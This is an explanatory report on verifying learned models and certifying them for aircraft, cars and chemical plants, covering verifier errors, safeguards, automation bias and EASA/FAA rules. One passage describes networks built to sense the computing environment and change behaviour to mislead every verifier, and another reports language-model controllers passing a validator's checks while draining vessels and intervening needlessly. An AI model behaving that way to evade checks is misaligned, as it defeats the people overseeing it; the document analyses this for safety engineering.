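The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements set for VGG-16. Those requirements concerned small changes to particular photographs. When the changes are small enough, most units keep the same sign, so a verifier has few separate cases to check. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth the size of VGG-16, but nobody proved anything about them. α,β-CROWN found altered images that changed the answer in 36 of 45 queries, although the best of these networks recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary testing.

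Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One design reached 83.5% accuracy when trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel value, and a verifier confirmed correct, stable answers for 66.0% of the test images. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, its accuracy fell to 57.2% and the confirmed share to 35.5%. An engineer may have to choose between a more accurate detector and one they can prove more about.

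### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can wrongly report that a property is proved, which is more dangerous than giving no answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested for such errors using networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. It revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

Tools also made errors in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers' count does not separate false proofs from badly reported counterexamples, so it overstates the number of dangerous mistakes.

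The competition may miss some false proofs because the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. A tool that reports "proved" gets full marks unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On 200 queries about small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, α,β-CROWN proved 123, while ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The score cannot distinguish the two, because the designers of the queries had removed most images with known counterexamples.

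Some of the "proved" answers were not meant as proofs. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is not sound. An assessor therefore needs to know how a tool produces its result.

Developers would not have to trust the verifier if it output each proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. It would also help assessors judge unconventional tools such as Vibecheck, which its creators built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Vibecheck came second and received no penalties.

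### Requirements that nobody can write down

For ACAS Xu, the rule "never report clear of conflict when an aircraft is close and directly ahead" can be written as a short list of inequalities on the network's numerical inputs and outputs. The engineer sets limits on the distance, angles and speeds, then requires that some other instruction score lower than "clear of conflict".

Verifying a pedestrian detector would mean proving that it reports a pedestrian for every image containing one. This requires defining those images in terms of pixel values, and nobody can write inequalities on pixels that pick them out. A program that could recognise exactly those images would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. Faster verifiers will not remove this obstacle, because the images must be defined before verification can begin.

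Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ that a person has labelled and require that the network give the same answer for every image x in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

In the vision-transformer queries, ε was one brightness step out of 255. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can stay the same or move one step up or down, so the region contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images. No test could cover them all. But the next photograph from a moving car would almost certainly fall outside the region, because even a slight shift in the scene changes many pixels by more than one step.

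More realistic changes can also be very small. In the queries about indoor objects, researchers calculated how the image changes when the camera moves, which is closer to what a robot would see than independent changes to each pixel. But their examples are movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of a four-thousandth of a degree.

A local proof is also useful only if the model's original answer is correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, a verifier may prove that it also misses her in every slightly altered version. And since nobody can run the proof in advance on images the car has not yet encountered, developers report the share of test images for which it succeeds. That share is a test result, so it holds only if the images the car encounters come from the same source as the test images. Local robustness proofs therefore do not reduce the doubts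 about distribution shift.

#### Proofs about generated images

One way around the problem is to describe a scene by a few numbers and use a second network to generate the image from them. Ladner and colleagues include an example, a camera-based controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. An image generator turns these four numbers into a picture, which the controller uses to steer. The verifier can treat the generator and controller as a single network with four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 queries.

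The proofs cover every picture the generator can draw from the stated inputs. If it never draws a puddle or a parked vehicle, the proofs do not cover scenes that contain one. Someone still has to show by testing that the generated pictures resemble what the camera will see. That may be easier than testing the controller in every position, but it is still a statistical argument.

### Proofs about arithmetic that the computer does not perform

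Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor and an aircraft computer may add up a unit's inputs in different orders and so get slightly different outputs from the same network.

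Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic inside Reluplex because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct verdict. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later showed that someone could exploit rounding errors to make a verifier give wrong results.

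The problem remains even if the verifier allows for its own rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations on the computer running them and change their behaviour accordingly. The networks misled every verifier in the study. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the attack matters most to a company that buys networks from a supplier it does not fully trust.

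For other networks, an engineer can leave a margin. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, proving y ≤ 0.599 in exact arithmetic guarantees y ≤ 0.6 on the real machine. Someone still has to establish that bound on rounding, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed calculation take much more computing than guarantees about exact numbers. An engineer can also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order as long as no number grows too large for its format.

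The competition has had trouble with rounding too. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input limits exactly. If its output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool avoids a penalty, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

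### Controllers with a few inputs

Proof is most useful for functions that resemble ACAS Xu, with a few measured inputs and requirements that engineers can state as inequalities. For some of these, verifiers can cover the entire operating range instead of small regions around examples. In the competition's queries about simple controllers, each network combines a controller, equations for how the system moves, and a function that marks which states are safe. The marked states must satisfy the safety limits, and the controller must never take the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools settled all 12 queries.

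Proving that each decision is correct does not prove that a sequence of decisions is safe. An ACAS Xu network could give acceptable advice at every moment and the aircraft could still collide. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for proofs about whole systems, with 12 problems and four tools. In one problem, a network of five layers with 20 units each controls a car's speed. The car is 79 to 100 metres behind another, which suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay larger than ten metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds.

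The network makes a new decision every tenth of a second, so the verifier has to follow 50 decisions. Each decision changes the car's acceleration, and therefore the speed and gap that the network uses to make the next one. Any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next step, so a proof that is easy for one decision may fail for 50. In another problem, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the verifier must also allow for the different ways the pilot might respond. Sasaki and colleagues call reasoning about whole systems a key challenge, and say that current methods cannot handle many of the very large networks in practical use.

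These proofs also depend on the equations that describe how the car or aircraft moves. If worn brakes slow the car less than the equations predict, the proof no longer applies. One set of competition queries about a drone replaced the equations with a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proofs applied to the network's imitation of that motion.

The cruise controller receives the gap as a number. If that number comes from radar, engineers can bound its error and include the bound in the proof. If it comes from a learned model that processes camera images, the proof holds only when the model is right. A team could prove that the car always brakes in time for an obstacle 80 metres ahead, and the car could still hit a pedestrian whom the camera system did not detect.

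### What partial proofs are worth

A proof can be useful without covering everything. The ACAS Xu proofs let engineers rule out one failure, a "clear of conflict" advisory when another aircraft is directly ahead, at least for the stated distances and speeds and subject to rounding. Searching for a proof can also expose faults that testers missed, as the altered traffic signs show.

Collins Aerospace, which has studied formal methods with the European aviation safety agency, supplied requirements of this kind for a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. The estimate must change in the right direction when an input changes, and it must stay within a given range when the inputs lie within given ranges. Chemical engineers could set the same kinds of requirements for a virtual sensor. Checking the purely learned shipping models this way might also have shown how little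 they responded to changes in speed.

Partial proofs can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a team proves that a controller cannot fail dangerously in conditions that make up 99% of its operating time. To show an overall rate below one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the team then has to show a rate below one in ten million hours in the remaining 1%. That takes about 30 million failure-free hours in those conditions, a hundredth of the three billion needed without the proof. But 30 million hours is still too long for most projects, and the unproved conditions may be the rare ones that are hardest to reproduce. For the most dangerous functions, proofs have to cover nearly all of the operating domain before testing can deal with the rest.

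It is harder to claim that proof reduces testing for camera perception, because nobody knows what share of future images will fall within the proved regions. If that share is close to zero, as it probably is when the proof covers only changes of one brightness step, the team still needs almost all of the original testing.

### How to find out how far proof can reach

For controllers with few inputs, a company could write the requirements before training, then prove that the controller meets them across its whole operating domain when run with the installed chip's arithmetic. An independent program would check the proofs. Investigators would then record whether each dangerous fault found in trials and service violated a proved requirement. A fault that did would indicate an error in the verifier, the installation or the equations for the plant. If the faults violated none of the proved requirements,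 the list of requirements was incomplete, and a faster verifier would not have helped.

Perception needs a different experiment, because the main doubt is whether the mathematical description of a disturbance matches the real one. A team could model how rain alters an image, then sort dry street scenes by whether it can prove that the detector would still find the pedestrian in the modeled rain. It would then film the same scenes in real rain. If the detector missed far fewer pedestrians in the scenes with proofs, the proofs would be evidence about how the detector performs in real rain. If the miss rates were equal, that would mean the proofs were valid only for the modeled rain.

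Ladner and colleagues suggest that future rounds of the competition keep some networks and requirements unchanged from year to year, which could make progress easier to measure. The most informative addition would be a detector that a car maker uses, tested at full image size and with changes as large as those on the road. The object detector in the 2026 queries was a reduced version that took images of 52 by 52 pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 requirements for it. Each required only that if the network had found an object in an image, it would still find that object after the image changed slightly.

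## Whether safeguards can make up for an unverified model

When neither testing nor proof can show that a model is reliable enough, engineers can add a safeguard. They must then verify the safeguard, which is usually much simpler than the model. They must also show that it still works when the model fails, which is harder.

### How the main designs work

The Simplex design surrounds a learned controller with three conventional parts: a monitor, a simple backup controller and a switch. While the learned controller issues commands, the monitor checks whether the aircraft or plant is approaching a state from which the backup could no longer recover. If it is, the switch gives control to the backup. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report by engineers from aircraft makers, NASA and the FAA, recommends this kind of design. It calls for the monitor and backup to have their own sensors,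 power and computers, and for only trusted components to operate the switch.

A safety cage monitors the model's inputs, its outputs or both. When something looks wrong, it rejects the model's output and hands control to a component that doesn't use machine learning, such as a fixed braking rule. Borg and colleagues recommended safety cages after their workshops with Swedish car engineers.

Independent sensors are another safeguard. A car can carry a radar that triggers the brakes when something is in the way, even if the camera's neural network has found nothing.

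A plant interlock works independently of the model, but it protects the plant only if it acts in time. Suppose a vessel can withstand 90 bar, the interlock trips at 80 bar, and the inlet valve takes two seconds to close. If the pressure never rises faster than 4 bar a second, it peaks at no more than 88 bar. But if a learned controller can open several feeds at once and raise the pressure by 6 bar a second, it can reach 92 bar, and the vessel may burst even though the interlock worked as designed. Engineers therefore have to limit what the model can command as well as check the interlock.

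Safeguards are attractive partly because IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow a monitor to take over the integrity level originally assigned to the model, as *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains. The team can then treat the model as unrelated to safety, but only after analysing whether one cause could disable both the model and the monitor, or whether a failure in one could spread to the other, and removing any such cause.

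The model's quality still matters when a safeguard is in place, because a poor model makes the safeguard necessary more often. If an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands and the plant needs it once every ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller causes a demand every month, the interlock will fail about once in 83 years.

### The chance that both fail

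Suppose a model misses 1 hazard in 100 and a safeguard misses 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same hazard 1 time in 100,000. Now suppose that a share β of the model's misses have a cause that also blinds the safeguard, such as glare that affects both cameras. With p for the model's miss rate and q for the safeguard's miss rate the rest of the time, the formula is

P(both miss) = p × [β + (1 − β) × q]

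If β is 1%, meaning that one in a hundred of the model's misses has a cause that also defeats the safeguard, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 1 in 9,100. That is about 11 times higher than if their failures were independent.

| Share of the model's misses that also blind the safeguard | Both miss, if the safeguard otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | Both miss, if it otherwise misses 1 in 10,000 |
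|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |

Making the safeguard ten times better hardly helps once 1% of the model's failures have a cause that also makes the safeguard fail, because nearly all the remaining failures come from that shared cause.

Two devices can also fail together without sharing any parts, so inspecting their wiring and power supplies would not reveal the problem. Suppose a tenth of all hazards occur in fog, and neither device ever misses one in clear weather. To have the same average miss rates as before, the model must miss 1 in 10 foggy hazards and the safeguard 1 in 100. Both then miss 1 in 1,000 hazards in fog, or 1 in 10,000 overall, which is ten times the rate you would get by multiplying their averages.

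This is why engineers disagree about using several learned models to check each other. Morikawa and Matsubara propose using three or more models that differ either in their kind of input or in their design, training data and development team. They argue that a simultaneous failure of three independent models might count as a "safe fault" under ISO 26262, which needs no further measures. But the standard uses that category for hardware, where faults such as a broken resistor are easier to treat as independent. Redman and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to make learned models independent enough for voting. Using separate teams may remove some shared mistakes, but fog will still make pedestrians harder for all the models to detect.

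Directly measuring how much a safeguard's failures depend on the model's takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the hazards the model misses, a team needs about 3,000 of those misses, and the safeguard must catch them all. If the model misses 1 hazard in 100, the team needs about 300,000 hazards to get that many misses.

### A safety cage that can only stop the car from braking

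SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, shows how much depends on the way the parts are connected. It runs only in a simulator and works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to a neural network.
2. The network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
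4. A short program applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the system's confidence is still above a threshold, the car brakes.

Steps 3 and 4 form the safety cage. It can cancel braking but never start it, so it protects against unnecessary braking but does not help when the network misses a pedestrian. The radar does not help in that case either, because the car brakes only if both the radar and the network detect something. If the network missed 1 pedestrian in 100 and the radar 1 in 1,000, the car would miss about 1,100 in 100,000. If either could trigger the brakes and their failures were independent, the car would miss 1 in 100,000, but it would also brake for every false alarm from either.

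The designers chose this arrangement after a hazard analysis. They judged that a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking, which can also kill. They therefore rely on the driver as the safeguard against a missed pedestrian. The requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, even though SMIRK is designed only for clear daylight on rural roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

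The cage is not very independent of the model, because its anomaly detector is also a neural network and learned from the same simulated images as the pedestrian detector. The anomaly detector was so unreliable on close-up images that the designers switched it off for objects within ten metres. A car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers that distance in half a second. The designers also made every rejection permanent, so if the cage mistakes a pedestrian for an anomaly even once, the car will not brake for that person.

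### Learned controllers in chemical plants

Process plants offer better conditions for safeguards, because their interlocks usually measure the danger directly. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column for 35 days. The controller had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and it took over a task operators had done by hand. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023.

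If the controller caused no dangerous situation in those 35 days (840 hours), the test-time formula gives 95% confidence only that it causes less than one every 280 hours on average. That is far too weak for a controller without a safeguard. With an independent interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands, the same record implies less than one accident in 280,000 hours, or 32 years. A full year without a dangerous situation would raise this to over 300 years. A safeguard can therefore make a short record useful, provided the controller cannot defeat the interlock.

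Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, has since tested a much less predictable kind of controller, using language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The models responded to upsets in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. They could adjust the settings of the ordinary controllers within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had written in advance, run approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down, but they could not move valves. A conventional program, the validator, checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for the more consequential changes, simulated the next six hours. The plant's interlocks remained in place.

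The plant stayed within its limits in 24 of 39 runs with basic control alone, and in all 39 with either conventional advanced control or the main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort. A fixed table of rules also kept the plant within its limits in all 15 runs where basic control had failed, but it identified the cause in only two of them, while the model identified it in all 15. The study therefore gives a plant owner little safety reason to choose the model over conventional control.

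Alhazmi then removed the validator, and the model still succeeded in all 39 runs. This is weak evidence that the model does not need checking, since a model that fails in up to 7% of such runs could plausibly have done the same. The model could also still choose only from the restricted menu of actions, so the experiment did not test a model with free control of the plant.

In three of 156 runs with four model configurations, an interlock shut the plant down. The validator had approved every action the models took in those runs. It checked one action at a time, and its simulation did not include the actual disturbance, so it could approve a series of steps that together emptied or overfilled a vessel. The interlocks did not have this weakness because they acted on the true state of the simulated plant.

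One of the three shutdowns began with a disturbance that would have corrected itself. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action. Most of these interventions did no harm, but a learned controller that intervenes unnecessarily can increase the number of demands on an interlock.

### What happens after the takeover

Redman and colleagues call the choice of what to do after an alarm the "steering problem". A satellite can point its antenna in a set direction, restart and wait for instructions. A driverless train can stop. A reactor can usually shut down, but this loses production and adds risk, because process accidents are concentrated in start-up and shutdown, as Alhazmi notes. An interlock that trips too easily can therefore make an accident more likely.

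An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to handle every situation in which the monitor might switch to it. This arrangement suits learned functions that improve on something conventional avionics can already do, such as saving fuel or smoothing the ride. If the learned part goes wrong, the aircraft loses only the improvement. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that the industry also wants learned models for new functions that conventional technology cannot perform, and these have no conventional backup. If an aircraft has several monitors, they may also go off together, as cockpit alarms often do, and each may start a different recovery action. Engineers have to show that these actions do not interfere with one another.

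Nobody knows how to check during flight whether a network has classified a camera image correctly, so Redman and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the aircraft is keeping a safe distance from others instead. A conventional program can do this using the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Classification errors then don't affect safety as long as every obstacle broadcasts its position, so the method does not help with obstacles such as a flock of birds.

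A car's safeguard has to find pedestrians with its own sensors, because they don't broadcast their position. Radar can detect a pedestrian without identifying it as one, but if the safeguard brakes for every solid object near the road, the car will keep stopping for signs and parked cars. To avoid this, the safeguard must identify each object or predict where it is going, so it starts to need the same abilities as the model it is supposed to check.

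### The cost of false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when a system checks often. SMIRK's requirements allow false detections in at most 0.1% of images. At ten images a second, a network that ran all the time could produce 36 an hour. SMIRK greatly reduces this number by running the network only when the radar suggests a collision is likely, and some of the false detections are real pedestrians with a badly drawn rectangle around them. But because the network runs only after the radar detects something, the car won't brake for a pedestrian the radar misses.

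The National Academies committee describes a similar trade-off for detectors that check whether a car has left its operating domain. Engineers have to set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every departure, but not so low that the car won't drive on ordinary days. If the detector uses a learned model to recognise fog, that model will also make mistakes.

The committee suggests a response that makes false alarms less disruptive. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and check again from closer range, or turn up its headlights at night. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop. This works only if the model's output is uncertain, because nothing prompts the car to slow down for a person the model has missed with high confidence.

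### People as the safeguard

The aircraft warning system analysed by Pai is allowed to miss 2 "No Entry" signs in 10,000 because the pilot is the main safeguard. That target depends on pilots looking for signs as carefully with the system as without it. Suppose a pilot overlooks one sign in 1,000. If the pilot and the system fail independently, both miss one sign in five million. If the pilot starts to wait for the warning and overlooks one sign in ten when none comes, both miss one in 50,000, which is 100 times as often with the same software.

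The pilot also needs time to react and stop the aircraft. At 30 knots, a three-second reaction followed by hard braking takes about 66 metres. The system has to recognise signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves little more than a second to collect its 12 images.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how several safeguards can fail together. An Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but then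 delayed its response by a second, a feature Uber had added to limit false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

That left the operator, who was watching a video on her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. Salay and colleagues warn about this kind of inattention. A more reliable model can make it worse because the supervisor has fewer reasons to watch, and so may be least ready when a rare failure comes.

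Clinicians usually have more time than a driver and examine each case themselves, but wrong advice still affects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

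Those figures do not include radiologists working without advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by about 11 percentage points, raising their error rate from about 27% to 38%. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the harm. Multiplying the model's error rate by the clinicians' unaided error rate would therefore underestimate how often both are wrong.

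Training may not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a language model scored about 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, and all three experiments used written or stored cases instead of patients under the doctors' care, so the size of the effect in a hospital is uncertain.

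### What would settle the question in each field

In a process plant, engineers could record every demand on the interlocks before and after installing a learned controller. They could also use a simulator to search for the most dangerous sequences of commands the controller is allowed to give. If the interlocks keep the vessel intact in every such sequence, and demands do not become much more frequent, the model itself needs little verification. The search would have to cover long sequences, because the validator in Alhazmi's study failed on those.

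Aircraft engineers could make the monitor hand over to the backup at the latest moment it allows and check that the backup recovers every time. They could repeat this in thousands of simulated situations and a smaller number of flights. They could also disable shared sensors and power supplies one by one to see whether any single loss stops both the learned part and its safeguard. The handover test is impossible for functions without a conventional backup.

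A car maker would need to know how its safeguard performs on the pedestrians its model misses. It could record data from the camera, radar and laser scanner across a fleet, have people label the recordings afterwards, and count how often the other sensors also missed a pedestrian that the camera network missed. It would have to report results for fog, darkness and heavy rain separately. Even low miss rates for each sensor alone would not show how often the sensors miss the same pedestrian.

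Hospitals would need two kinds of study. A trial could compare patients whose clinicians used the model with patients whose clinicians did not, to show whether the combination of clinician and model helps overall. Another experiment, on past cases, could insert wrong advice at a realistic rate, such as once in 50 cases. The rate matters because half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors, and doctors who see mistakes that often may check more carefully than doctors who have seen dozens of correct answers in a row.

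## What aviation and road-vehicle authorities accept

In the 2000s, NASA let neural networks adjust the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. The networks kept learning in flight so that the aircraft would stay controllable if something broke. Engineers simulated damage, for example by locking a tail surface, and the pilot could switch back to the conventional controls. The flights showed that a research aircraft could fly with such a network, but manufacturers still had no way to put one into an airliner. In 2022, according to the talk *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, there was still no recognised way to show that a learned system, even a low-criticality one, met aviation rules.

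Since then, aviation authorities have responded to the worries about learned models by listing the evidence they want before approval. Road-vehicle authorities mostly ask about the whole car, and in the United States a manufacturer can put a car on the road without federal approval.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its requirements for machine learning in a concept paper in March 2024. The paper is guidance, but EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for products that the ordinary rules do not cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority takes a similar approach. Its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* states that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for such systems.

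EASA's central idea is learning assurance. Conventional development assurance gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected mistakes in requirements and code. Learning assurance extends this to mistakes in data and training, and also requires evidence that the model generalises and stays stable under disturbances.

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from tests of single units to tests of the whole system. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, turned the V into a W. In the first half, the team writes requirements for the learned component, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it on the development computers. In the second half, the team converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again, because conversion can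 change the model's outputs, for example through rounding. If the team later changes the aircraft's computer, it must work out which checks to repeat.

#### Data and operating domain

Before training, the team must write requirements covering where the data came from, how people labelled them, how accurate they are, and whether they represent the conditions in which the system will work. The team must also keep the training, validation and test sets independent of one another.

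EASA might relax its requirement for a separate test set for less critical functions, allowing some overlap with the other data sets. That would save money but weaken the best evidence that a model has not overfitted.

EASA defines the operating domain at two levels. For a camera that finds the runway, the domain of the whole system might include the weather, the time of day and the angle of approach. The domain of the learned component adds properties of the images, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's domain can be narrower than the system's if the model performs well in only some of the system's conditions. In exceptional cases it can be wider, because training on slightly worse visibility than the system will operate in may improve the model near the limit.

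The permitted range of one quantity can also depend on another, to account for combinations that separate limits would miss. The team must write requirements for monitoring the domain during operation and for detecting inputs outside it. But someone still has to describe conditions such as weather in words, and fog, like a pedestrian, is hard to specify. EASA relies on experts to review these descriptions.

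#### Evidence of generalisation

EASA also wants developers to quantify how much worse a model may perform on new data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this usually takes both theoretical analysis and tests on varied data. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, manufacturers that would benefit from a workable approval process.

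Theoretical bounds for large networks tend to be much looser than the margin from a good test set, so the number will probably come from testing. Its reliability will depend on how closely the test data match the operating domain. EASA sponsored the MLEAP research project to work out how to meet the requirement. The concept paper acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

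If nobody can explain a model well enough, EASA lets the developer deal with the remaining risk by other means, such as a safeguard. But in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

### Limits on authority and criticality

EASA grades learned functions by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and the person is either watching remotely or not involved. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2.

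EASA also limits learned components according to how dangerous a failure would be. For now, it will not accept a component trained by supervised learning if it contains any item at development assurance level A or B, the two strictest grades. If the model learned from unlabelled data, EASA accepts only level D, the mildest grade with any safety effect. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes lower an item's grade by dividing a function between independent parts, but they may not lower the grades of items within a learned component.

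EASA says it set the cap because there is little operating experience and no accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. The amount of testing required may also explain why level C is a natural place to stop. The FAA's guidance for large aircraft gives a maximum rate for each class of failure, and the test-time formula converts that rate into hours of testing.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Does EASA accept learned components? |
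|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Not yet |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Not yet |

A hundred aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would take 11 months to complete 300,000 hours and 91 years to complete 30 million. Authorities do not normally apply such rates to software, but a team that knows its model makes errors has to measure how often it makes them, and the cap falls roughly where that measurement stops being practical.

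### The state of the European rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). According to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), EASA planned to continue the rulemaking until the end of 2027.

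In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, which fits the evidence on inattentive drivers and misled radiologists.

The third issue of the concept paper is also a draft, which EASA (2026) released in June and opened to comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 functions and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore read what EASA is considering for a system that acts without supervision, but cannot yet rely on the draft guidance.

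### A joint standard for both sides of the Atlantic

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that both EASA and the American authority, the FAA, will accept. For conventional software, that standard is DO-178C. Since 2019, a joint committee of the American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent for learned models, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

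Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for publishing the standard, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave 31 December 2026. As of October 2026, the standard does not appear to have come out. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this edition will also be limited to frozen models that learned from labelled data.

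EASA and the FAA both take part in the committee but have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft has too much on how to develop a model and too little on how to evaluate the finished one. This objection reflects the old problem that good development procedures are weaker evidence for a learned model than for a hand-written program.

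### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts with individual applications instead of general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets principles but no deadlines (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The FAA wants to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm and with models that stop learning before installation. It records its agreement with each applicant in an issue paper, which specifies how a novel design will meet existing regulations.

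In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed the properties it wants applicants to measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe both authorities' expectations, which are more similar than the authorities' methods.

| Worry | What EASA asks for | What the FAA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Independent data sets; a number for how far performance may fall on new data | The expected error on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in the model's output |
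| Behaviour outside the data | A defined operating domain, and detection of inputs outside it | Data that cover all valid inputs; an account of what the model does with others |
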